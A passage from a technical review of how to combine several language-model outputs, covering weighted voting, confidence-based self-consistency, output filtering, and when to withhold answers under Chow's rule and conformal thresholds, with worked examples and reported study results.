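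Many questions have more than two possible answers, and a wrong output then has several ways to be wrong. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the rule to questions with $K$ options. They shuffle the options at random, so that a wrong output is equally likely to land on any of the wrong labels, and show that the best weight is

$$w_i = \log\frac{(K-1)\,p_i}{1-p_i}$$

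This weight is zero at $p_i = 1/K$, the accuracy of a random guess. An output with a 40% chance of being right counts against its own answer on a yes-or-no question, with a weight of −0.41, but in favour of it on a question with four options, with a weight of 0.69. A cut-off at 0.5 would discard the output in both cases.

More options also bring the weights closer together, because the formula adds $\log(K-1)$ to each of them. An output with accuracy 0.9 should get 5.4 times the weight of one with accuracy 0.6 when there are two options, but only 1.7 times when there are ten. Plain voting therefore loses less accuracy compared with optimal weighting. Ai and colleagues simulated 10,000 questions with four independent agents whose accuracies were 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With two options, plain voting was right 85.1% of the time, worse than the best agent alone, and optimal weighting was right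 91.4% of the time. With ten options, plain voting was right 95.5% of the time and optimal weighting 96.8%.

If all the outputs are equally accurate, they get equal weights and the rule reduces to plain voting. This happens when one model is sampled repeatedly and its track record is the only evidence of each output's accuracy.

### When the accuracies are only estimates

The proof assumes that the designer knows each expert's accuracy, but in practice the designer has to estimate it. Berend and Kontorovich consider experts who have each answered $m$ test questions and got $k$ right. Putting $k/m$ directly into the log-odds formula gives an infinite weight to any expert with a perfect record, and perfect records are common when there are few test questions.

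Suppose five experts all have an accuracy of 0.8 and each has answered five test questions. The chance that exactly one of them got all five right is about one in three. Under the formula, that expert alone then decides the ensemble's answer, so the ensemble is right 80% of the time, compared with 94% for a plain vote.

One remedy is to use the weight $k/m - 1/2$, which can never exceed one half. The drawback is that this rule cannot take full advantage of a truly excellent expert. Another remedy is to start from a prior belief about the expert's accuracy. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the best weight is

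$$w = \log\frac{1+k}{1+m-k}$$

An expert that answers all five questions correctly then gets a weight of 1.79 instead of infinity, and two experts that each answer four correctly can narrowly outvote it.

Berend and Kontorovich compared these rules in simulations with five experts. In the first, they chose accuracies that made the capped rule fall as far short of the optimum as possible. With very few test questions, the prior-based rule did best and the simple log-odds estimate did worst, but the simple estimate overtook the others at about 13 questions per expert. In the second, with accuracies drawn at random from 0 to 1, the simple estimate needed about 60 questions on average to overtake the capped rule, and the prior-based rule stayed ahead of both throughout.

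In the first simulation, the estimated rules performed roughly between plain voting and the optimum, so estimation error reduced the gain from weighting but did not make it worse than plain voting. But plain voting was easy to beat there because the experts differed widely. Estimated weights are most likely to do worse than plain voting when the experts are nearly equal, as in the example with five experts at 0.8, because plain voting is then already optimal and the estimated weights add only noise.

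Good experts are also harder to weight precisely than mediocre ones. With 100 test questions, the estimated accuracy of an expert who is right 80% of the time is typically off by four percentage points, which puts the weight between about 1.2 and 1.7. For an expert who is right 98% of the time, the typical error is only 1.4 points, but that puts the weight between about 3.3 and 5.1.

Overconfidence does more damage for the same reason. Suppose a system converts each output's stated confidence directly into a log-odds weight. Two outputs have a stated confidence of 0.9 and are right 90% of the time, while a third has 0.99 but is right only 70% of the time. The third gets a weight of 4.60 and the other two total 4.39, so the system always follows the third and is right 70% of the time. A plain vote would be right 93.6% of the time. So would a cut-off that kept every output with a stated confidence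 above 0.8, because it would treat 0.9 and 0.99 the same. The best reply from supporters of discarding is that a crude rule loses information but also limits the damage a bad estimate can do.

Estimates do not always require questions with known answers. If errors are independent, accurate models agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do. On yes-or-no questions, models $i$ and $j$ agree with a probability $a_{ij}$ that satisfies

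$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$$

Three models give three such equations, which are enough to solve for the models' accuracies if each model is better than chance. For example, agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% imply accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Ai and colleagues fit accuracies to agreement rates in a similar way and then apply their weights.

They tested this on four models, including GPT-4o and Phi-4, and three datasets. Weighting raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.7% on UltraFeedback, where the models predict which of two responses has the higher rating in the dataset. It raised accuracy from 89.3% to 90.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 85.2% to 85.8% on predicting which women would drop out of a maternal health programme. Weighting beat plain voting in 47 of 48 cases, which covered 16 combinations of models on each of the three datasets.

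Those results support weighting over plain voting, but another test in the same paper supports discarding the weaker models' outputs. When Ai and colleagues added the weaker model from each of the four families, the weighted vote over all eight did worse on all three datasets than the weighted vote over the original four. On MMLU, the eight-model weighted vote reached 88.6% with the better of two fitting methods, which was below the plain vote of the original four. With independent errors and correct weights, extra models could never lower accuracy. Either the estimated weights were wrong or the models shared mistakes, as models from the same family may well do. Shared mistakes also distort the estimates, because two models that make the same errors agree often and therefore look accurate.

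### Weighting by the model's own confidence

Repeated sampling requires a score for each output, which the model itself can supply. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) introduced *confidence-informed self-consistency* (CISC), which samples several outputs, gets a confidence score for each, and takes a vote weighted by those scores.

They compared four scores. *Response probability* is the probability the model gave to its own output, adjusted for length. For the two *verbal* scores, the model rates its confidence after answering, using 0 or 1 for one score and a scale from 0 to 100 for the other. *P(True)* asks the same 0-or-1 question but uses the probability the model assigns to "1" as the score, so two outputs that would both get a "1" can still receive different scores. The rating prompt adds only about 20 tokens to an output that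 is usually hundreds of tokens long.

CISC then converts the score $c_i$ of each of the $m$ outputs into a weight:

$$\tilde c_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^m e^{c_j/T}}$$

The denominator is the same for every output on a question, so it does not affect which answer wins. The *temperature* $T$ controls how much differences in confidence matter. CISC becomes plain voting at a very high $T$, where all the weights are nearly equal, and picks the most confident output's answer at a very low $T$. Suppose two wrong outputs agree and each have a score of 0.90, while one right output has a score of 0.99. The right output counts for 1.09 times as much as each wrong one at $T = 1$, so it loses to the pair, but it counts for 2.46 times as much at $T = 0.1$ and wins.

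Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 2 to 123 billion parameters. Each model answered about 17,000 questions 30 times each. The questions came from GSM8K and MATH (mathematics problems), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and Big-Bench-Hard (a mixed set of reasoning tasks). The researchers tuned $T$ for each model and type of score on a tenth of the data, then compared the two kinds of vote on smaller sets drawn repeatedly from the 30 outputs.

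Weighted by P(True), a vote over 5 outputs was on average as accurate as a plain vote over 8.4, and a weighted vote over 10 matched a plain vote over 18.6, with 46% fewer outputs. The gain in accuracy was much smaller. At 10 outputs it was 1.1% in relative terms, which would raise an accuracy of 70% to 70.8%. It was largest on MATH, at 2%. Plain voting improves slowly after the first few outputs, so it needs many more to gain even one percentage point.

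The results for 10 outputs varied with the type of score:

| Score | Outputs saved | Relative gain in accuracy | Calibration error | Within-question discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal, 0 or 1 | 10% | 0.2% | 0.005 | 52.2% |
| Verbal, 0 to 100 | 30% | 0.4% | 0.046 | 56.1% |
| Response probability | 31% | 0.8% | 0.090 | 59.0% |
| P(True) | 46% | 1.1% | 0.030 | 62.3% |

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the outputs are right, so that outputs with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Calibration error measures how far the score departs from this. The best-calibrated score in the table was the least useful for voting. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this with a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones right 5% of the time. If every answer to an easy question has a confidence of 0.95 and every answer to a hard one has 0.05,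 the score is perfectly calibrated. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, its AUROC over all outputs is 0.95. Yet it is useless for a weighted vote, because all the answers to any one question have the same weight.

They therefore propose *within-question discrimination*, which measures how often a right output has a higher score than a wrong output for the same question. This is essentially AUROC restricted to such pairs, and it ranked the four scores in the same order as their gains from voting. Even P(True) scored the right output higher in only 62% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, which is consistent with accuracy rising by only about one percent. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, often found values near 50% for such scores on newer reasoning models.

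The paper also shows that weighting can do worse than plain voting when confidence counts for too much. With verbal scores from 0 to 100 and an untuned temperature of 1, the weighted vote did 1.4% worse than plain voting at 10 outputs and 2.6% worse at 30. On that scale, a five-point difference makes one output count for about 150 times as much as another, so the most confident output almost always decides. Choosing the output with the highest P(True) score and ignoring the votes did 4.5% worse than plain voting at 10 outputs. Using confidence only to break ties still gained 0.7%, well over half of the full method's gain, so most of the benefit came from questions where the plain vote was tied.

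### Filtering the outputs and weighting the rest

Weighting and discarding can also work together. *VecCISC* (Petullo, George and colleagues, 2026) starts from a version of CISC in which a critic model rates each output's reasoning from 0 to 1 in a separate call. These calls are expensive, so VecCISC removes some outputs before they reach the critic.

It first groups the outputs by their final answer, then turns each one's reasoning into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Within each group, it sorts the outputs into clusters and keeps the most typical one from each cluster. The critic rates only these, and a weighted vote among them picks the answer. Because each answer's outputs are clustered separately, no answer is dropped before the vote. The filter mainly removes repetition, although Petullo and colleagues hope that picking typical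 outputs also avoids faulty reasoning.

The VecCISC paper tested five models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with 20 outputs per question. Full CISC was 0 to 1.6 percentage points more accurate than plain voting, and about 0.6 points more accurate on average, which broadly confirms the earlier result. With the better of two clustering methods, VecCISC's average accuracy was never lower than CISC's and at most 0.7 points higher, and it made 30% fewer calls to the critic.

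Petullo and colleagues claim that VecCISC cuts total token use by 47%, but their other figures imply a saving of about 28%. The critic accounts for 77% of all tokens, and the larger of the two reported savings in critic tokens is 36%. A more serious problem is that they compare the methods only at 20 outputs each. If the critic uses 77% of CISC's tokens, a plain vote could draw about four times as many outputs with the same number of tokens.

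In their control experiment, keeping a random selection from each answer group instead of the typical outputs usually lowered accuracy below that of plain voting, in one case from 76.9% to 54.7%. The size of the drop is puzzling, since a random selection of the same size would leave each answer with as many votes as clustering does. But capping the outputs per answer does remove some of the evidence that plain voting relies on. If twelve outputs give one answer and three give another, and the system keeps at most three of each, the two answers tie.

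Weights can also apply to individual tokens instead of whole outputs, as in ensembles that average several models' probabilities for each next token. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the system has to match one model's tokens to another's, and a bad match can corrupt the average. *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models should have produced "epinephrine". The system matched the ending "rine" from one model to a token that begins with a space, and the ensemble wrote a broken word.

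CoRE, an ensemble method, treats one model as the main one and the others as assistants. For each token, it measures the gap $\delta$ between an assistant's probability and the average over all the models, then multiplies the assistant's probability by $e^{-\delta/\sigma}$, with $\sigma = 0.5$. A gap of 0.4 cuts the probability by 55%, and a gap of zero leaves it unchanged. To weight each model as a whole, CoRE adds up these factors over the vocabulary and divides the sum by the *entropy* of the model's predictions, which is low when the model is confident. As written, the sum covers tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all with probabilities close to zero and therefore factors close to 1. The sum hardly varies between models, so the weight depends almost entirely on confidence.

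Zeng and colleagues added CoRE to four existing ways of combining models and tested them on six benchmarks. CoRE raised scores by an average of 1.3 points with two models and 2.8 points with three. All four methods gained more from CoRE with three models, partly because adding the third model had lowered their average scores without CoRE. For the weakest method, adding the third model lowered the average from 61.6 to 59.1 without CoRE but raised it from 64.6 to 65.5 with CoRE. The method with the best token matching gained only 0.3 points with two models and 0.5 with three, and CoRE slightly lowered its scores in three of twelve cases, so much of CoRE's benefit seems to come from repairing bad matches.

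CoRE needs every model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Unlike log-odds weighting, it also does not account for how often each model is right. It relies on agreement and confidence instead, so it reduces an assistant's influence when that assistant alone is right and gives extra weight to a model that is confidently wrong.

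## The case for withholding the final answer when outputs disagree

Weighting and discarding both select an answer, even when its lead is narrow. In the earlier multiplication example, the right answer won a weighted vote by 1.7 to 1.3, and a user who sees only "17,802" cannot tell how close the vote was. If a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, as with a drug dose, those who favour withholding want the system to give none until it has better evidence.

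### What a wrong answer has to cost

The engineer C. K. Chow turned this argument into a calculation in 1957, for machines that read printed characters, and developed it further in 1970. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $c$, and silence is worth 0. If the leading answer is right with probability $p$, giving it is worth on average

$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

This is positive only when

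$$\frac{p}{1-p} > c$$

so the system should answer only when the odds of being right exceed $c$. If a wrong answer costs nine times what a right one is worth, the system needs odds above 9, or a probability above 0.9. The scoring scheme with a penalty $\tau$ described earlier leads to the same rule, with $c = \tau/(1-\tau)$.

To apply the rule to a vote, a designer needs the odds for each possible split. Take five independent outputs, each right with probability 0.8, on questions with two equally likely answers. By the log-odds rule, only the size of the lead matters, and each vote of the lead multiplies the odds by 4. Out of 1,000 questions, the splits come out as follows:

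| Vote | Leading answer right | Leading answer wrong | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 328 | 0.3 | 1,024 |
| 4 to 1 | 410 | 6.4 | 64 |
| 3 to 2 | 205 | 51 | 4 |

A plain majority vote gives 942 correct answers and 58 wrong ones. Requiring four of the five outputs to agree gives 737 correct answers and 7 wrong ones, so coverage falls to 74% and selective accuracy rises from 94.2% to 99.1%. The stricter rule removes nearly nine-tenths of the errors, but it withholds four correct answers for every wrong one it prevents. It is therefore better only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a correct one does good.

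The average value of each policy per 1,000 questions depends heavily on $c$:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Always answer | Require four of five | Require all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 884 | 731 | 327 |
| 10 | 363 | 670 | 324 |
| 100 | −4,850 | 65 | 296 |

Requiring unanimity becomes the best policy only when $c$ passes 64, and above 1,024 the system should never answer.

Designers often do not know $c$ in advance. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) described the choice with a curve that plots the error rate among the answers given against coverage, with one point for each threshold. In the example, the error rate is 5.8% at full coverage, 0.9% at 74% and 0.1% at 33%. Withholding answers at random would leave it at 5.8% throughout, so the curve's distance below that flat line measures how well the votes separate right answers from wrong ones. The curve also gets flatter as coverage falls. The four-vote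 rule removes 256 answers, of which 20% are wrong, while unanimity removes 416 more, of which only 1.5% are wrong.

### Voting thresholds on real questions

In the example, all the questions are equally hard. The model that Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues use gives each question two properties. *Deceptiveness*, $\delta$, measures how strongly one particular wrong answer tempts the model, and *bewilderment*, $\eta$, is the chance that an output gives some other wrong answer. A single output then gives

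- the right answer with probability $(1-\eta)(1-\delta)$,
- the tempting wrong answer with probability $(1-\eta)\,\delta$,
- another wrong answer with probability $\eta$.

The model assumes that the other wrong answers are too scattered to win a vote. The most common answer in a very large ensemble is then right whenever $\delta$ is below one half, whatever $\eta$ is.

This shows how a threshold on the winner's share of the vote can withhold a right answer or pass a wrong one. With $\delta = 0.25$ and $\eta = 0.2$, the right answer gets about 60% of a large vote and the tempting one 20%. The winner is almost certainly right, but a system that requires 70% agreement would withhold it. With $\delta = 0.9$ and no bewilderment, the tempting answer gets 90% of the vote and passes. The winner's lead over the runner-up is a better guide in the first case, but neither measure helps in the second,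 because a mistake that most outputs share can pass any agreement threshold.

Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues tested voting thresholds on arithmetic and on medical records. In the arithmetic test, 50 runs of Llama3-70B-instruct answered multiplication problems and longer expressions without showing work. Stricter voting raised selective accuracy on the longer expressions from 0.48 to 0.65, a smaller gain than the one on multiplication mentioned earlier. Voting raised overall accuracy above that of a single output only when the model could show its work. In that case, strict thresholds improved selective accuracy further.

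For the medical test, the smaller Llama3-8B-instruct read 500 heart-surgery reports from two Philadelphia hospitals. It extracted the ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out per beat) and the severity of mitral valve narrowing and leakage.

| Item extracted | Accuracy, one output | Accuracy, vote | Selective accuracy, strict vote | Highest possible coverage, strict vote |
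|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction | 94% | 94% | 98% | 96% |
| Valve narrowing | 85% | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Valve leakage | 70% | 74% | 93% | 80% |

The last column follows from the paper's theorem that a stricter threshold never adds correct answers. For valve leakage, a strict vote can be right on at most 74% of reports, so if 93% of its answers are right, it can answer at most 80% of the reports. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues call the losses in coverage and overall accuracy relatively modest.

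*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) reports exact counts that can be compared directly with the example of five outputs at 0.8. The study ran 130 prompts five times each through four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, giving 520 cases of five outputs. All five outputs agreed in 421 cases, and the shared answer was right in 381 of them. In the other 99 cases, the most common answer was right 38 times and wrong 61 times. Answering only on full agreement gave 81% coverage and 90.5% selective accuracy, compared with 80.6% accuracy when the system always answered.

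Under Chow's rule, withholding those 99 answers is the better choice once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 0.62 times the value of a right one. In the idealized example, the break-even penalty for the closest votes was 4 times that value. Real questions vary in difficulty, so disagreement also suggests that the question is hard for the model. The figures that Arana and colleagues report for a looser threshold imply that even when the vote was four to one, the leading answer was right a little under half the time, whereas the independence formula gives 98.5%.

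Full agreement was also less reliable than the formula suggests. The five outputs agreed on a wrong answer in 40 of 421 cases, while five independent outputs with 0.8 accuracy would almost never do so. A designer applying Chow's rule should therefore measure the odds for each split on questions with known answers instead of deriving them from average accuracy.

Part of this result comes from an easy type of task. Thirty of the prompts set a formal constraint, such as returning a list in a particular data format. The vote counted whether each output met the constraint, which is close to grading the outputs. Disagreement had an AUROC of 0.96 on those prompts, but only 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.68 on mathematics.

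### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that worked on past questions may have worked by luck. *Conformal* methods correct for this by using questions with known answers to choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee about the next question. *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) applies such a method to repeated sampling. The system takes 16 outputs per question, scores each, and holds a weighted vote. It answers only if the winning answer's share of the total weight exceeds a threshold $\lambda$.

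The designer first chooses a target $\alpha$, the largest acceptable share of questions on which the system gives a wrong answer. The system then runs on $n$ calibration questions. Raising $\lambda$ can only turn answers into silence, so the number of wrong answers never rises with it. The method picks the lowest $\lambda$ at which the share of calibration questions answered wrongly is no more than

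$$\alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{n}$$

With a target of 10% and 200 calibration questions, this limit is 9.55%, which allows 19 wrong answers. The limit is slightly below the target so that if the system also gets the next question wrong, its 20 errors in 201 questions are still just under 10%. The argument requires the new question to be *exchangeable* with the calibration questions, meaning that the system is as likely to err on it as on any of them.

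The guarantee holds for any model and any score, however poor, but it limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not just those answered. At 50% coverage, a 10% target therefore allows a fifth of the given answers to be wrong. A system that never answers also meets any target. In three of the ten combinations of model and dataset that Gu and colleagues tested, a plain vote could meet a 5% target only by withholding every answer. In those three cases, all 16 outputs must have given the same wrong answer on at least 10 of the 200 calibration questions.

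Whether withholding improves selective accuracy depends on a condition that Gu and colleagues call *separability*. Let $S_{\text{right}}$ be the share of right answers that pass the threshold and $S_{\text{wrong}}$ the share of wrong ones that do. If $p_v$ is the accuracy of the vote when the system always answers, and $\Delta = S_{\text{right}} - S_{\text{wrong}}$, the gain in selective accuracy is

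$$\frac{p_v\,(1-p_v)\,\Delta}{S_{\text{right}} - (1-p_v)\,\Delta}$$

Withholding raises selective accuracy if and only if $\Delta$ is positive, meaning that right answers pass more often than wrong ones. In the example with five outputs at 0.8, the four-vote rule passes 78% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones. With $p_v = 0.942$, the formula gives a gain of 4.9 percentage points in selective accuracy, from 94.2% to 99.1%.

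Gu and colleagues present the formula as a way to predict accuracy from calibration data, but this gives the same number as measuring accuracy directly on the calibration questions that pass the threshold. Separability is a weaker condition than Chow's. The four-vote rule easily satisfies separability, but it still reduces overall value if the harm from a wrong answer is less than four times the benefit of a right one.

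The experiments used four small open models on GSM8K, MATH, the hardest MATH problems (MATH-Hard) and questions that require combining facts from several passages (HotpotQA). In the results below, a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) scored the outputs, and the target was 10%. The last column gives the break-even cost that the reported figures imply, relative to the value of a right answer.

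| Dataset and model | Accuracy, always answering | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 87.3% | 94.4% | 90.4% | 0.5 |
| MATH, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 62.3% | 50.1% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| MATH-Hard, Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 54.8% | 83.7% | 0.2 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | 70.4% | 53.3% | 81.6% | 1.4 |

On MATH-Hard, nearly five of every six withheld answers were wrong, so withholding is worthwhile even if a wrong answer does little harm. On HotpotQA, more than half of the withheld answers were right. Selective accuracy rose by 11 points there, but answering everything is better unless a wrong answer does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. A stricter target also raises this threshold. Moving from 10% to 5% on GSM8K withheld about 96 more right answers and 51 more wrong ones per 1,000 questions, which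 is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.9 times as much harm as a right one does good.

The paper's main result is that accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82% with plain voting to 90% with withholding. Most of this gain came from weighting the votes, which raised accuracy to 87.3% without withholding any answers. This supports combining the two methods, because with better weights, the vote picks the right answer more often and the winning answer's share of the vote is a better guide to when to withhold it.

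### A mathematics system that declines to answer

Withholding an answer makes sense in research mathematics because a wrong proof can take an expert days to refute. Aletheia, an agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models, can decline to return a solution. One part writes a proof, another checks it, and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the attempts run out. The relevant disagreement is between the writer and the checker, since Aletheia does not count votes. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a separate checking step finds flaws that the model overlooked while writing.

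Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of 30 olympiad-level problems and scored 96% on those 29. On an internal set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, and just over 82% of those answers were right. It withheld far more answers on the harder set, as a system with a useful checker should, but the error rate among the answers it gave still rose from about 4% to nearly 18%. Aletheia also scored higher on both sets than Gemini Deep Think, the system it builds on, did at any level of computation. Withholding alone cannot explain the higher scores because it never adds correct answers, whereas revising solutions probably does.

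A smaller test used FirstProof, ten problems that mathematicians took from their own research in February 2026. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of the agent with different base models. Both returned solutions to the same six problems and nothing for the other four. For each of the six, most of the experts consulted judged at least one solution correct, although two of seven disagreed on one of them.

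The six-out-of-six result overstates how well the agent judged its own work, because the team used its expertise to choose the better of two solutions to each problem. One version was right on four of its six answers and the other on five, so their selective accuracy was 67% and 83% at 60% coverage. One of the failures was a proof with a critical flaw, and another misread a term in the problem. An additional check had removed a wrong solution to a seventh problem before the experts saw it. These percentages are rough because there were so few problems.

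### The right answers that withholding loses

Critics of withholding point to the right answers that never reach the user. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that certifies a model's answer only when it can express the reasoning as a proof and verify it. On 185 problems, the model alone was right 83.8% of the time. The system certified 105 answers, of which 97 were right, and declined 80, of which 58 were right. Accuracy was 92.4% on the certified answers, but the system withheld 2.6 right answers for every wrong one. Users who treat an unanswered question as a failure would be better off with the model alone.

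The usual reply is that a withheld question can go to another model or a person, so its value need not be lost. Another is that withholding an answer saves the cost of checking it. Suppose an expert checks every answer the system gives, and each check costs a fraction $h$ of what a right answer is worth. A right answer then gains $1-h$, and a wrong one loses $h$. Under Chow's rule, the system should answer only when the probability of being right exceeds $h$. The answers that *Theoria* declined were right 72.5% of the time, so declining them is worthwhile only if a check costs more than 72.5% of what a right answer is worth.

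That is plausible for a long research proof and much less so for a sum that a calculator can confirm. Feng and colleagues suspect that expert time is so limited that many researchers would accept fewer solutions in return for more accurate ones. The checking load can be large. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, and about half of them were unverified at the time.

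### Guarantees that hold only on average

A guarantee about all questions together can hide poor results on some of them. Suppose that on 900 of 1,000 questions each output is right 80% of the time, as before. On the other 100, each output is right only 40% of the time, because most outputs fall for the same wrong answer. Requiring four votes out of five has opposite effects on the two groups:

| Questions | Accuracy, plain vote | Coverage, four of five | Selective accuracy, four of five |
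|---|---|---|---|
| 900 easier | 94.2% | 74.4% | 99.1% |
| 100 harder | 31.7% | 42.4% | 20.5% |
| All 1,000 | 88.0% | 71.2% | 94.4% |

Overall, the system gives a wrong answer to 4% of questions, which meets a 5% target. In the harder group it gives a wrong answer to 34%, and the stricter rule has made its answers there less accurate, because when most outputs tend towards a wrong answer, a large majority is more likely to be wrong than a small one. If the harder questions come mainly from one group of users, such as speakers of one language, those users get the least accurate answers while the average improves.

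In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) studied image and text classifiers on five datasets. Withholding uncertain predictions raised average accuracy but could widen the accuracy gaps between groups, and in some groups accuracy fell. When they trained classifiers to be about equally accurate on every group before any withholding, withholding improved accuracy for all groups.

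Conformal methods do not remove the problem by themselves, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the average. A designer who knows the groups can calibrate a separate threshold for each, but this needs far more data. With a 5% target, a threshold calibrated on 200 questions can let through 9 wrong answers. If those questions are split into ten groups of 20, each group's threshold must be high enough to exclude every error in its sample, so the system answers fewer questions. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) developed guarantees that can hold within chosen groups, for systems that delete doubtful claims from longer texts.

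The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a designer usually has only one. Gu and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with 20 random splits of the data. For a 10% target, the error rate averaged close to 10% but typically varied by about two percentage points from split to split, so it must have exceeded the target on some splits.

The most serious limitation is that new questions must resemble the calibration questions. If the harder group in the example grows from a tenth of the questions to half, the four-vote rule gives wrong answers to 17% of all questions, more than three times the target. A designer might notice the change without knowing any correct answers, because coverage drops from 71% to 58%. But if the new questions were so misleading that nearly all the outputs gave the same wrong answer, coverage would rise along with the errors.

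## Whether confidence scores identify the wrong outputs

Discarding, weighting and withholding outputs all require a score that separates wrong outputs from right ones. A score can do this better than chance and still be too weak to improve a vote, because acting on it also removes or discounts some right outputs. How good the score has to be depends on how accurate the model is.

### How sharp a flag must be

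Suppose a model is right with probability $p$, and a flag marks a share $s$ of its wrong outputs and a share $a$ of its right ones. The odds that a flagged output is right are

$$\frac{a}{s}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the odds that an unflagged output is right are

$$\frac{1-a}{1-s}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Under the break-even rule, discarding a flagged pair helps when the squared odds of a flagged output are lower than the odds of an unflagged one. Substituting and cancelling gives

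$$\left(\frac{s}{a}\right)^2\cdot\frac{1-a}{1-s} \;>\; \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Call the left side the flag's *sharpness*. It depends only on the flag, and the right side depends only on the model.

A model that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1 of being right. A flag that marks 50% of its wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones has a sharpness of 45, well above 4, so discarding the marked outputs helps. A flag that marks 25% of the wrong outputs and 15% of the right ones has a sharpness of only 3.1, so discarding hurts. This weaker flag is still informative, since the outputs it marks are right 71% of the time and the others 82%. But adding a pair of marked outputs to a vote among unmarked ones still improves the vote, so the system should count the marked outputs.

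A more accurate model needs a sharper flag:

| Wrong outputs marked | Right outputs marked | Sharpness | Model accuracy above which discarding hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | 3.1 | 76% |
| 60% | 20% | 18 | 95% |
| 50% | 10% | 45 | 98% |
| 50% | 5% | 190 | 99.5% |

The second row is the flag from the earlier example, which helped a model with 80% accuracy and hurt one with 97%.

A flag can miss most errors and still be sharp if it almost never marks a right output. A flag that marks 10% of wrong outputs and 1% of right ones has a sharpness of 110, but it removes so few outputs that it seldom changes a vote. Low detection rates were common when developers first used language models as checkers. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve models on 900 responses that experts had already marked for errors. Even the best models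 of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, caught only a small share of the errors, and voting among several checks did not help.

A confidence score has no single $s$ and $a$, because each threshold gives a different pair. If the scores of right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, however, the AUROC determines all the pairs. With the threshold set to flag 10% of right outputs, the requirement looks like this:

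| AUROC | Wrong outputs marked | Sharpness | Model accuracy above which discarding hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 20% | 4.4 | 81% |
| 0.70 | 29% | 11 | 92% |
| 0.80 | 46% | 36 | 97% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 149 | 99% |

In Taubenfeld and colleagues' tests of confidence-weighted voting, the best confidence score ranked right outputs above wrong ones for the same question 62% of the time. By this calculation, discarding outputs based on that score would barely break even for a model with 80% accuracy. With a stricter threshold, flagged outputs would be more likely to be wrong, but fewer would be flagged. The calculation also assumes, like the break-even rule, that each question has two possible answers and that errors are independent.

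### Keeping only the most confident outputs

The best-known results in favour of discarding outputs come from DeepConf, which Fu and colleagues introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence*. It builds on the token confidence defined earlier, which is high when the model strongly prefers a few tokens. Averaging this over a whole output can hide a short stretch where the reasoning broke down, so DeepConf also uses *group confidence*, the average over overlapping windows of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. Fu and colleagues noticed that group confidence drops sharply where a model repeatedly writes words such as "wait" and "however".

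An output's score can then be its lowest window confidence, the average of the lowest tenth of its window confidences, or its *tail confidence*, which is the average confidence over its last 2,048 tokens. Tail confidence focuses on the end of the output because a solution can start well and go wrong in the final steps.

Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 outputs for each problem. In each of 64 runs, they drew 512 of these outputs, kept the most confident 10% or 90%, and held a vote weighted by confidence. They then averaged the results across runs. The table compares a plain vote over all 512 outputs with a vote that weights each output by its mean confidence and a vote that keeps only the 10% with the highest tail confidence. It covers the AIME and HMMT contests and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

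| Model and test | Plain vote | Weighting only | Top 10% by tail confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3% | 85.7% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 82.7% | 75.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 72.5% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
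| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 63.8% | 63.8% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA-Diamond | 72.2% | 72.3% | 72.5% |

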